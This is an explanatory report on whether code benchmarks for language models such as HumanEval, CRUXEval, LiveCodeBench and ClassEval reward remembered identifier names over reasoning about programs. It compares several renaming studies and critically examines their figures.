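# Do code benchmarks for language models reward remembered names rather than reasoning about programs?

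## What does it mean for a code benchmark to reward names instead of reasoning?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models. A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text, including source code, to predict what comes next in a sequence. In some benchmarks, the model writes code from a description. In others, it repairs faulty code or works out what a given piece of code will do. People tend to read a high score as a sign that the model understands programs.

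One way to test that reading is to change the names in a program without changing its behaviour, and see whether the model's answers change. Models often score lower after such a change. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) took this as evidence that current benchmarks "reward memorization of naming patterns rather than genuine semantic reasoning". That conclusion combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

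### What renaming changes and what it leaves alone

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable (a label for a stored value), a function (reusable code that takes inputs and returns a result), a parameter (a function's label for one of its inputs) or a class (a bundle of data and functions). The short Python function below contains five identifiers.

```python
def count_long_words(words, min_length):
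    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) >= min_length:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The function counts the words that have at least a given number of letters. For the list "tea", "coffee", "water" and a minimum length of 5, it returns 2, since "coffee" has six letters and "water" has five. The programmer chose the names `count_long_words`, `words`, `min_length`, `total` and `word`. The other words are part of Python. `def`, `for`, `if` and `return` are keywords, and `len` is a built-in function that measures length.

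The computer uses an identifier only as a link, so a program's behavior depends on which uses share a name, not on how the name is spelled. In Python's reference manual, *Execution model* states that names refer to objects, and that each use of a name refers to the binding (the tie between a name and an object) made in the innermost function that contains the use. If someone replaces every `total` with `var3`, each use still refers to the same number, and the computer carries out the same steps.

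Renaming here means this consistent replacement. In *Renaming For Everyone*, Misteli (2021) describes it as the refactoring that programmers apply most often. A refactoring is a rewrite that improves a program's design and preserves its behaviour.

Le and colleagues used four kinds of replacement name. Applied to the function above, they might look like this:

| Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Cross-domain | Misleading |
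|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count_long_words` | `func1` | `lIlI` | `dilate_artery` | `find_longest_word` |
| `words` | `var1` | `lIIl` | `plasma` | `candidates` |
| `min_length` | `var2` | `llIl` | `femur` | `start_index` |
| `total` | `var3` | `IlIl` | `insulin` | `longest` |
| `word` | `var4` | `lIll` | `enzyme` | `current` |

Neutral names are placeholders that carry no hint of purpose. Look-alike names carry no hint either, and they are also hard to tell apart, so a reader can lose track of which variable is which. Cross-domain names come from an unrelated field, here medicine. Misleading names point to the wrong behaviour, as in the last version written out in full:

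```python
def find_longest_word(candidates, start_index):
    longest = 0
    for current in candidates:
        if len(current) >= start_index:
            longest += 1
    return longest
```

All five versions return 2 for the same list and the same number. Someone who trusted the misleading name would answer "coffee".

Renaming can sometimes change what a program does, and an experiment that overlooks this will count a fault in the renamed program as the model's error. The simplest case is a clash with a name already in use. *Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java* (Gąsienica, 2009) gives the example of a parameter `y` that the line `x = y` copies into a field `x` (a variable that belongs to an object). If the parameter is renamed to `x`, the line becomes `x = x`, which copies the parameter onto itself and leaves the field unchanged.

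Keyword arguments are another exception. Python allows a caller to pass an input by its parameter's name, as in `min_length=5`, and the official Python tutorial lists a call with an unknown parameter name as invalid. Renaming a parameter therefore requires renaming it in every such call too. Programs can also print their own names. In Python, `count_long_words.__name__` gives the text "count_long_words", so any output that includes it changes when the function is renamed.

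Renaming can cause subtler trouble in programs that use reflection, which means they look up their own parts while running, often through a piece of text such as "i" that matches a field's name. If a renaming tool changes the field but not the text, the program breaks or, worse, keeps running but uses a different field that has the old name. In *RefaFlex*, Thies and Bodden (2012) carried out 21,524 automated refactorings on three Java programs that use reflection. A standard programming editor would have wrongly permitted 1,358 of them, about 6%, although they changed the program's behaviour. The refactorings included changes to types and access rights as well as names, and the programs were chosen because they use reflection, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary renaming goes wrong. The risk is much lower for short, self-contained benchmark functions than for large codebases.

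The most important exception for benchmarks is the public interface, the names that outside code uses to call a program. If a test calls `count_long_words` and the program now offers only `func1`, the test fails even though the logic is intact. An experimenter can rename the call in the test as well, or leave public names alone. Either way, it is safe practice to run the original and renamed programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Le and colleagues used a renaming tool that avoids name clashes and checked the renamed code by running it.

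### Two channels in one text

A language model might use names, even though they do nothing for the computer, partly because it learns from code that people wrote for other people. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) trained simple statistical models on ten Java projects, with the comments removed, and on English text, to predict each token (a word or symbol) from the few before it. They measured the average surprise per token in bits, where a lower figure means more predictable text. English levelled off a little under 8 bits, while code was far more predictable and fell below 2 bits in some cases.

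Java's grammar does not explain all of this regularity. A model trained on one project predicted that project better than it predicted the other nine, and about half of its successful suggestions were tokens particular to the project, not Java keywords. So even a very crude model learns the vocabulary of the programmers whose code it was trained on.

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of this mixture, in which code has two channels. The formal channel specifies what the computer does, and the natural-language channel, made up mainly of identifiers and comments, explains the code to human readers. Developers read both channels, but computers ignore the natural-language one. A developer who sees a function correctly named `quicksort` can assume that it sorts a list without stepping through it.

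Casalnuovo and colleagues also argued that the two channels in code (the natural language of names and comments, and the algorithm the code executes) constrain each other. Programmers tend to choose conventional names and a conventional code structure together for a given computation, so a familiar name is evidence about the code around it. But names can be wrong and comments can be out of date, and the researchers proposed looking for bugs where the two channels conflict.

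Le and colleagues used this distinction to predict that removing names would hurt models' performance on tasks that depend on what the programmer intended, such as summarising a class, but would largely preserve it on tasks about execution.

### What the main benchmarks ask for

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives a short English description and the function's first line, which contains its name and parameters. The model writes the rest of the function, and the graders run it against an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

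*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests models on existing code, using 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. In output prediction, the model is given the function and the input and must state what the function returns, without running it. In input prediction, it is given the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. The graders run the function to check either answer. Code Llama, a language model, generated the functions, which are named `f` in the benchmark's sample problems.

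*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 and records each one's release date. Models write solutions, repair failed ones, predict the output of a given program, and predict the right output from the problem statement alone. About 17 hidden tests per problem grade the programs the models write.

*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 hand-built Python tasks that ask a model to write a class rather than a single function. The model receives a skeleton with the class name, the first line of each method (a function inside a class), descriptions and examples, and fills in the code. Around 33 tests check each class, and the code must keep the interface those tests call. One skeleton describes a class called `VendingMachine` with a method called `purchase_item`.

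*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python repositories (shared stores of a project's code). The model receives a report and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, or set of edits. The project's tests determine whether the patch succeeds. For each problem, at least one test must have failed before the original human-written fix, known as the gold patch, and passed after it. Other tests check that the model's patch has not broken anything else.

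Researchers still build on these benchmarks. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench's execution task among the tests of whether models can follow code as it runs. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) presents a harder successor to ClassEval and reports results for models such as GPT-5.1.

The benchmarks differ in how much a model could learn from their names. A function called `f`, for example, gives it very little to recognise. Le and colleagues adapted ClassEval and LiveCodeBench for output prediction and found that the median variable name was about eight characters long in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench, where contestants favour names like `a` and `n`.

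**Pass@1.** The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, researchers often estimate it from many attempts. Chen and colleagues drew *n* answers per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would be correct as

pass@*k* = average over problems of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

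where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. For *k* = 1 it equals (*n* − *c*)/*n*, so the whole expression reduces to *c*/*n*. A problem with 150 correct answers out of 200 contributes 0.75.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data, makes a score less meaningful. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their model was trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public host of source code, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to problems from one contest site. Du and colleagues also wrote ClassEval from scratch to avoid contamination, which took about 500 person-hours.

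Comparing scores on problems released at different times can help detect contamination. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from one contest site, LeetCode, that appeared after August 2023, while GPT-4o's scores dropped for problems after October 2023 and Codestral's for problems after January 2024. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o, the drop came close to the model's own release or training cutoff. Contamination is a more likely explanation than harder contests, which should have lowered all three models' scores at the same point. Using new problems prevents contamination only for a while, because a problem that was new to the models of 2024 may be old to a model trained in 2026. The same is true of hand-written problems once they are published.

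### The invariance that output prediction should obey

Output prediction is where the case against relying on names is cleanest. Write *S* for a program's structure (everything except the spelling of its identifiers), *N* for its names, *x* for the input and *y* for the output. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and that falls under none of the exceptions above,

*y* = *g*(*S*, *x*).

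*N* does not appear on the right-hand side. The structure and the input determine the output, so the names add no information about it. A model that answers by semantic reasoning, that is, by reasoning about what the program does, should therefore give the same answer before and after renaming.

Semantic reasoning has to follow changes in a program's behaviour as well as ignore changes in its names. If `>=` becomes `>` in the word-counting function and every name stays the same, "water" no longer counts and the correct output falls from 2 to 1. A model that kept answering 2 would look stable under renaming but would be wrong here.

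The principle concerns the information names carry, not the effort they save. A name like `quicksort` can save a human reader work even when careful tracing would reveal the same information, so a model that makes more mistakes without names may still be reasoning, only less reliably. The principle also does not apply to every task. A summary of what a class is for may depend on the programmer's purpose, which the code's structure alone does not settle, and some names in ClassEval and SWE-bench are part of the instructions.

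### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is name sensitivity, which means that a model's answers change when only the names in a program change. To establish it, an experimenter needs pairs of programs verified to behave identically, the same inputs and instructions for both, and enough repeated runs to separate the effect of the names from ordinary variation between attempts. This evidence would not explain why the answers change. An unchanged average score does not rule out name sensitivity, because some answers may become wrong while others become right.

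The name-keyed recall hypothesis is that familiar names cause a model to produce an answer it remembers from training. Contamination makes such recall possible but does not prove it, since a model may have seen a problem in training and still work through it afresh. A lower score after renaming does not prove it either, because look-alike names, for example, could make the code harder to follow.

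Tests where recall and reasoning give different answers provide better evidence. Le and colleagues gave models familiar programs with new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones, and counted how often the models still returned the published output. They left out cases with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. If a model returns the published output under the original names but stops doing so under new ones, the names were probably helping it recall that output.

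To say that a benchmark rewards name-keyed recall is to make a further claim, about the test itself. In output prediction, the grader checks only the answer, so on the benchmark's published input a remembered output earns the same credit as a computed one. The evidence has to show that recall occurs on the benchmark's own items, and often enough to change a score or a comparison that people rely on. If renaming lowered every model's score by eight points, the benchmark might overstate them all and still rank them correctly, but if it lowered one model's score by two points and its rival's by fifteen, the ranking would be in doubt.

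The claim also depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to test whether a model can trace a program's execution, it shouldn't reward remembering a name. In a test of work on ordinary software, however, where names are meant to be read, some reliance on them is part of the skill. A stable score after renaming doesn't rule out contamination, because a model could recognise a HumanEval problem from its English description, or a contest solution from its structure, even with every identifier replaced.

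## Do models predict program output less well when only the names change?

Output prediction is a good test of name sensitivity because changing the names in a program doesn't change its correct output. Le and colleagues asked four language models to predict what programs from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench would return, first with the original names and then with new ones. Scores fell in almost every comparison, by anywhere from a fraction of a point to more than 20 points.

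### Four models and four kinds of new name

Le and colleagues wanted programs that take some effort to trace, so they selected them by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. This is roughly one more than the number of decisions in the code. The word-counting function in the previous section has a complexity of 3, with one loop and one `if`. The researchers required at least 6 for a LiveCodeBench solution and at least 15 for a ClassEval class, which left 96 solutions and 37 classes.

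The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. For ClassEval, a model received a whole class and a test that calls its methods, and had to fill in the value the test would produce. For LiveCodeBench, it received a function and one call to it. Both prompts told the model to work through the program step by step before answering, so the drops can't be explained by a demand for an instant answer. The LiveCodeBench prompt also included a worked example.

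Le and colleagues say they ran each sample five times. The table shows Pass@1, in percent, for the original programs and the four kinds of renaming.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
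| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Of the 32 renamed scores, 31 are lower than the original. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick's score on ClassEval, which rose from 81.1% to 83.4% with neutral names. Fourteen of the drops are smaller than five points, and seven are ten points or more. The drop for a single model can vary greatly with the kind of name used. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 lost 20.7 points with look-alike names and 0.2 points with cross-domain ones.

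Le and colleagues wrote that nearly all models had double-digit drops on LiveCodeBench. Three of the four models lost at least ten points under at least one kind of renaming, but only 6 of the 16 comparisons show a drop that large, and DeepSeek V3 never lost more than 7.5 points.

Averaged over the four models and two benchmarks, look-alike names lowered scores by 11.7 points, cross-domain names by 5.6, neutral names by 5.3 and misleading names by 3.6. It is unexpected that misleading names had the smallest effect, because they should have had the largest if the models were simply relying on what names mean. Look-alike names, which lowered scores the most, contain no false information but are hard to tell apart.

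Renaming lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.7 on ClassEval, which is also odd, because the short names in LiveCodeBench's contest programs give a model less information to lose. Part of the reason may be that replacing a name like `n` with a medical term such as `adrenaline_fd` makes a short program longer and stranger to read.

Pass@3, which allows three attempts, fell in 28 of the 32 comparisons, stayed level in two and rose in two. This measure helps separate occasional slips from persistent failures. With look-alike names on ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 scored 69.3% at the first attempt and only 73.8% with three, so it mostly kept failing on the same items. Llama 4 Maverick gained more from extra attempts with look-alike names on LiveCodeBench, rising from 56.4% to 69.3%.

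### Some problems with the figures

All 40 LiveCodeBench scores, Pass@1 and Pass@3, match whole numbers out of 147, truncated to one decimal place. The most likely explanation is that the 96 programs had 147 test inputs in total and that each Pass@1 score counts one answer per input, since an average over five runs would usually fall between multiples of 1/147. Five runs with one answer per program would produce 480 answers, and no whole number out of 480 gives 75.5%, GPT-4o's Pass@1 with neutral names.

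If that is right, some of the drops are tiny. DeepSeek V3's drop from 99.3% to 98.6% with neutral names is a difference of one answer, as is GPT-4o's drop with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's drop with look-alike names is a difference of 35 answers, which is much harder to dismiss. The ClassEval results need extra caution because they cover only 37 classes.

Le and colleagues motivate the experiment with an earlier table in the same paper, in which renaming lowers Pass@1 from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The table identifies neither the model nor the kind of renaming. No model in the main experiment has the same two baseline scores, and neither does the four models' average, which is 85.1% on ClassEval and 90.4% on LiveCodeBench. Perhaps the preliminary test used a different selection of programs. Renaming lowers scores in both experiments, but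 it is unclear whether the preliminary test is independent evidence or an earlier pass over some of the same material.

Le and colleagues also give two interpretations of their results that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they treat the lower scores as a sign that benchmarks reward memorised naming patterns. In the conclusion, they write that "behavior-level metrics remain largely invariant except where names are semantically active". The main results don't fit either interpretation well.

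"Largely invariant" is too generous a description, because 17 of the 32 comparisons show a loss of at least five points. The exception for meaningful names doesn't justify the phrase, since the average loss was larger on LiveCodeBench, where names mean less. The phrase fairly describes DeepSeek V3 on LiveCodeBench with neutral or cross-domain names, but not Llama 4 Maverick on the same programs. The conclusion makes more sense as a comparison with summarisation, where some of the losses on ClassEval were even larger.

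The abstract has a different weakness, which is that a fall in score shows that the names had been helping but not how. Le and colleagues show that GPT-4o correctly traced one program to 7.0 under both its original and its look-alike names. Since the model can trace renamed code, they suggest that overall accuracy falls because it sometimes recalls an answer instead of tracing. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a model that traces one program correctly may still make more slips across a hundred. Their case for memorisation therefore has to rest on a separate test for remembered outputs.

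### Renaming beside other rewrites

A model that stumbles over any unfamiliar version of a program has a more general problem than dependence on names. To find out whether names are special, one has to compare renaming with other changes that leave behaviour alone. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, made that comparison with five kinds of rewrite:

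- renaming a variable, for example from `sum` to `uoWIfiQc`
- mirroring a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`
- swapping the two branches of an `if`-`else` statement and reversing its condition
- turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop
- partly unrolling a loop, which means moving one of its repetitions outside the loop as a separate copy

They applied these rewrites to 479 LiveCodeBench programs and the 800 functions in CRUXEval. For each kind of rewrite, they created up to two variants of each program, with at most one change per variant, and checked that the variants still behaved like the original.

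The examples in Orvalho's (2026) talk, *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs*, use much milder renaming than Le and colleagues did. Only one variable is renamed, while the function and the other variables keep their names. Even that was sometimes enough to cause an error. In one contest solution, a set called `arr` was renamed `eAJMfVcq`, and both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3 predicted the wrong output.

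The first version of the study, from May 2025, covered six small models with freely available weights. On average, renaming had little effect on their scores. The changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1 on LiveCodeBench, and from a loss of 3 to a gain of 3 on CRUXEval. Swapping `if`-`else` branches hurt the two strongest models, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder, more than renaming did. On LiveCodeBench, the swap lowered their scores by 7 and 6 points, while renaming did not lower them. On CRUXEval, the swap lowered their scores by 8 and 5 points, while renaming changed each by about 1.

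Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also counted the programs that a model got right in at least one version, original or renamed. For SemCoder on LiveCodeBench, including the renamed versions raised this share from 48.0% to 71.6%. The model therefore failed on the original but succeeded on a renamed version for nearly a quarter of the programs. Its average score on the renamed programs was 49%, almost the same as on the originals, so many other answers must have gone from right to wrong.

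Some of that movement could come from the extra attempts, since a model that guesses will get more programs right if it guesses more often. This is a poor explanation for SemCoder, which the researchers ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token and should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. The other five models ran at 0.1, which allows a little randomness. Qwen2.5-Coder's share rose from 62.0% to 82.9%, and rerunning it on the unchanged programs would be necessary to tell how much of that rise came from the names.

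### Newer models and a puzzling rise

In May 2026, Orvalho presented revised results that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3. The table shows the effect of renaming on both benchmarks. Its last column gives the share of correct LiveCodeBench answers that came with flawed reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed | CRUXEval, original | CRUXEval, renamed | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
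|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 44.7 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 38.8 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama3 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 38.2 | 23.8 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 54.7 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 3.0 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 50.6 | 55.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.8 | 66.2 | 0.2 |

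Seven of the eight models scored higher after renaming, on both benchmarks. Random strings are unlikely to help a model understand a program, and the scoring offers a simpler explanation. SemCoder scored 48.0% on the original LiveCodeBench programs in both versions of the study, but its score on the renamed programs rose from 49% in the 2025 version to 62.4% in the revision. One would expect such a rise if a program now counts as solved when the model gets either of its two renamed variants right, since the model would then have two chances with the new names and only one with the old.

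The revised results for the other rewrites seem to have the opposite fault. After loop unrolling, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% on LiveCodeBench, Gemini-3 from 100% to 29.6%, and SemCoder from 48.0% to 15.2%. In the 2025 version, SemCoder's score had not dropped after the same rewrite. All three models, strong and weak, kept about 30% of their original score. This would happen if only about 30% of the programs contained a loop that the researchers' tool could unroll, and the rest were counted as failures.

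Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite drops of up to 70% as evidence that even the best models are fragile. That figure comes from loop unrolling and may mostly reflect how many programs the tool could change. The revised tables don't justify concluding that renaming is harmless and restructuring is very harmful. The 2025 averages are a better basis for comparing the two, although they cover only small models.

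Gemini-3 is the only model that did worse after renaming, losing 32 points on LiveCodeBench and about 11 on CRUXEval. Having two chances per program can't explain a drop, and neither can a shortage of renamed programs, since GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the same set. Gemini-3's starting score on CRUXEval, 76.8%, is suspiciously low. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the unchanged benchmark. Something in the other study's set-up, possibly its 90-second time limit, probably made Gemini-3 miss answers it could have got right. If that happened more often with renamed programs, part of the drop doesn't reflect how well Gemini-3 understood them.

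### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts check the reasoning in the explanations that models gave with their correct LiveCodeBench answers. The reasoning was flawed for about half of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama3's, 3% of Qwen3-Coder's, and 0.2% of GPT-5.2's and Gemini-3's. The abstract gives a range of 10% to 50% for models trained on code, which roughly fits the older models but is too high for the strongest ones.

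The researchers gave most models more than one try, telling the model when an answer was wrong and asking again. GPT-5.2 reached 8.6% of its correct answers only after this feedback, so its LiveCodeBench score in the table is not a true Pass@1.

Some of the judgements look lenient. Two of the examples of sound reasoning after feedback in the paper's appendix contain mistakes. In the first, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. Its second answer, 7, was correct, but its explanation listed only 1 and 2 from the first range, which would give a total of 6. In the second, GraniteCode had to say whether "a" is an acronym of "an" and "apple". It answered "true", was told this was wrong, and switched to "false", the only other possibility. Its explanation gave the first letters of the two words as "an", when they are "aa".

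If the experts passed other answers like these, the weaker models' share of flawed reasoning is higher than the table suggests. Either way, a small model's score in output prediction can exaggerate how well it follows a program. A correct answer with flawed reasoning didn't necessarily come from the names in the program, because a model can also guess, especially between true and false, make two errors that cancel out, or write an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

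### What the two studies establish

Together, the two studies are good evidence that at least some models are sensitive to names. Llama 4 Maverick got 35 fewer answers right, out of what appear to be 147, when look-alike names replaced the originals. SemCoder changed many of its answers when a single variable was renamed, even though its settings allowed almost no randomness. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the kind of name, and whether the experimenter renames one identifier or all of them, so the studies don't support a single general figure.

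Neither result identifies a cause, and the two teams use memorisation to explain opposite findings. Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help models recall answers, so scores fall when those names are removed. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that their first six models were somewhat steadier on CRUXEval than on LiveCodeBench, and suggested that the models might have memorised CRUXEval's outputs because the benchmark is public. Both explanations could be right, since a model might recognise one program by its names and another by its structure. But if memorisation can make a score either fall or hold steady after renaming, the scores alone can't establish whether a model has memorised anything.

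## Do stronger models and longer reasoning remove the effect?

On short programs, longer reasoning removes most of the effect in models that reason accurately. Strength alone does not remove it, since strong models that answer without first working through the code can lose more from renaming than weak ones do. Among the newest models with published results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point after renaming, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared to lose 23 points, probably because of a fault in the experiment.

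### Strong models that answer at once

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 output-prediction questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. In the main experiment, the models had to answer directly, in at most 200 tokens. The researchers then replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with neutral placeholders, and ran every changed program to check that it still worked.

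Renaming lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names. CRUXEval's functions are all named `f`, so renaming them removes little information, while LiveCodeBench's functions have meaningful names even though many of its variables don't.

The three models with the best scores on the original LiveCodeBench programs lost the most points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.8% to 57.1%, DeepSeek V3 from 67.8% to 51.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 66.0% to 47.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost only 4.3 points. A weak model has fewer right answers to lose, but the top three also lost the largest share of theirs, between 23% and 27%. This may be because strong models are better at using descriptive function names. With no room to trace the program, a strong model can guess the output from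 the name, either because it remembers that problem or because it knows what such functions usually do.

Lam and colleagues' conclusion that larger and newer models are more robust is based on a combined score for several kinds of change, and doesn't hold for renaming alone. On LiveCodeBench, the four general-purpose Qwen2.5 models lost 7.2, 9.9, 10.8 and 8.5 points, in order of size, and the three Llama 3.1 models lost 4.3, 1.4 and 3.9.

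Results from other tasks also give little reason to expect that greater ability alone will solve the problem. In *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for finding code that matches a description, even the best models did much worse once the original names were removed. In an older experiment on writing code, larger models did worse than smaller ones after the names of two built-in Python functions were swapped.

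### Room to reason

When Lam and colleagues told the same models to work step by step, with up to 2,000 tokens, the models generally became more accurate, and their scores fell less when the code was altered. The researchers renamed everything, made the conditions more convoluted and added useless code all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of renaming. GPT-4o lost 19.7% of its original score when it answered directly and 4.9% when it worked step by step. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the loss shrank from 36.6% to 6.2%. Some weaker models didn't benefit in this way, and Llama 3.1 8B's loss grew from 22.3% to 27.6%.

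Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They ran one, OpenAI's o3-mini, at two effort levels. The table shows each model's original score in percent and the change in points after three kinds of alteration.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Combined code change | Misleading comments | Misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
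| o3-mini, low effort | CRUXEval | 97.6 | −1.8 | −4.3 | −10.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | LiveCodeBench | 99.0 | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | CRUXEval | 98.1 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −13.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | LiveCodeBench | 100.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CRUXEval | 95.4 | −1.3 | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench | 99.8 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | CRUXEval | 93.3 | −0.9 | −3.1 | −0.8 |
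| QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 99.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |

None of these models lost more than 1.8 points under the combined change, even though it included renaming every function, parameter and variable. They did write between 1.5 and 2.4 times as many tokens on average, but the useless code also made the programs longer, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the renaming. A reasoning model could still be sensitive to names without a lower Pass@1 if it uses more tokens to reach the same answer.

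Lam and colleagues tested misleading comments and hints, but not misleading names. The comments were false descriptions of the code in general terms, and the hints were plausible but false claims about what the program does. More reasoning sometimes made things worse. On LiveCodeBench, the hints lowered o3-mini's score by 19.6 points at low reasoning effort and 28.4 at high effort. QwQ-32B's score fell by only about a point, but its reasoning ran out of control on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. In one of them, it reached the correct output, rechecked it over and over because of the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

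The computer ignores comments, just as it ignores names. But a comment can make an outright claim about the answer, and a model might reasonably take it as information from the person asking. We therefore can't infer from the hint results how much a misleading name would hurt a reasoning model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) offers more direct evidence, since misleading names in that study led small reasoning models to make more confident errors.

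The final version of *CodeCrash* reports in its abstract an average drop of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Both figures average the combined code change with misleading comments, printed messages and hints, so neither measures the effect of renaming.

### Fourteen models with borrowed names

Spiess and colleagues also measured the effect of renaming on CRUXEval. They replaced all the names in each program with names drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, with more common names more likely to be drawn. The new names are familiar words but unrelated to the code, so a list of numbers might be called `path`. CRUXEval's original names carry little information, so this tests the effect of distracting names more than the loss of useful ones.

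The table gives accuracy in percent for the 14 models. Its last column comes from a separate test with new inputs, described below.

| Model | Original names | New names | Change | All ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 12.25 | 11.13 | −1.12 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 1.5B | 40.00 | 35.50 | −4.50 | 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.00 | 34.38 | −2.62 | 11.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 7B | 62.63 | 61.50 | −1.13 | 27.34 |
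| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88 | 34.63 | −3.25 | 11.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 8B | 66.13 | 61.25 | −4.88 | 29.68 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.63 | 40.50 | −2.13 | 16.81 |
| Nemotron 7B | 47.00 | 44.75 | −2.25 | 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.50 | 16.00 | −6.50 | 3.80 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.88 | 47.00 | −1.88 | 21.11 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63 | 66.13 | −2.50 | 33.48 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 | −3.32 | 82.75 |
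| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 | −23.49 | 56.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 | −0.87 | 97.16 |

Every model did worse after renaming, by an average of 4.3 points, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2. The drop was statistically significant for six of the 14 models, including GPT-5 Nano but not Gemini 3 Pro. Restructuring the code, for example by swapping branches or changing loop types, lowered these two models' scores more than renaming did. GPT-5 Nano lost 9.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 3.5. The accuracies in the paper's discussion differ from those in its table for some models, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

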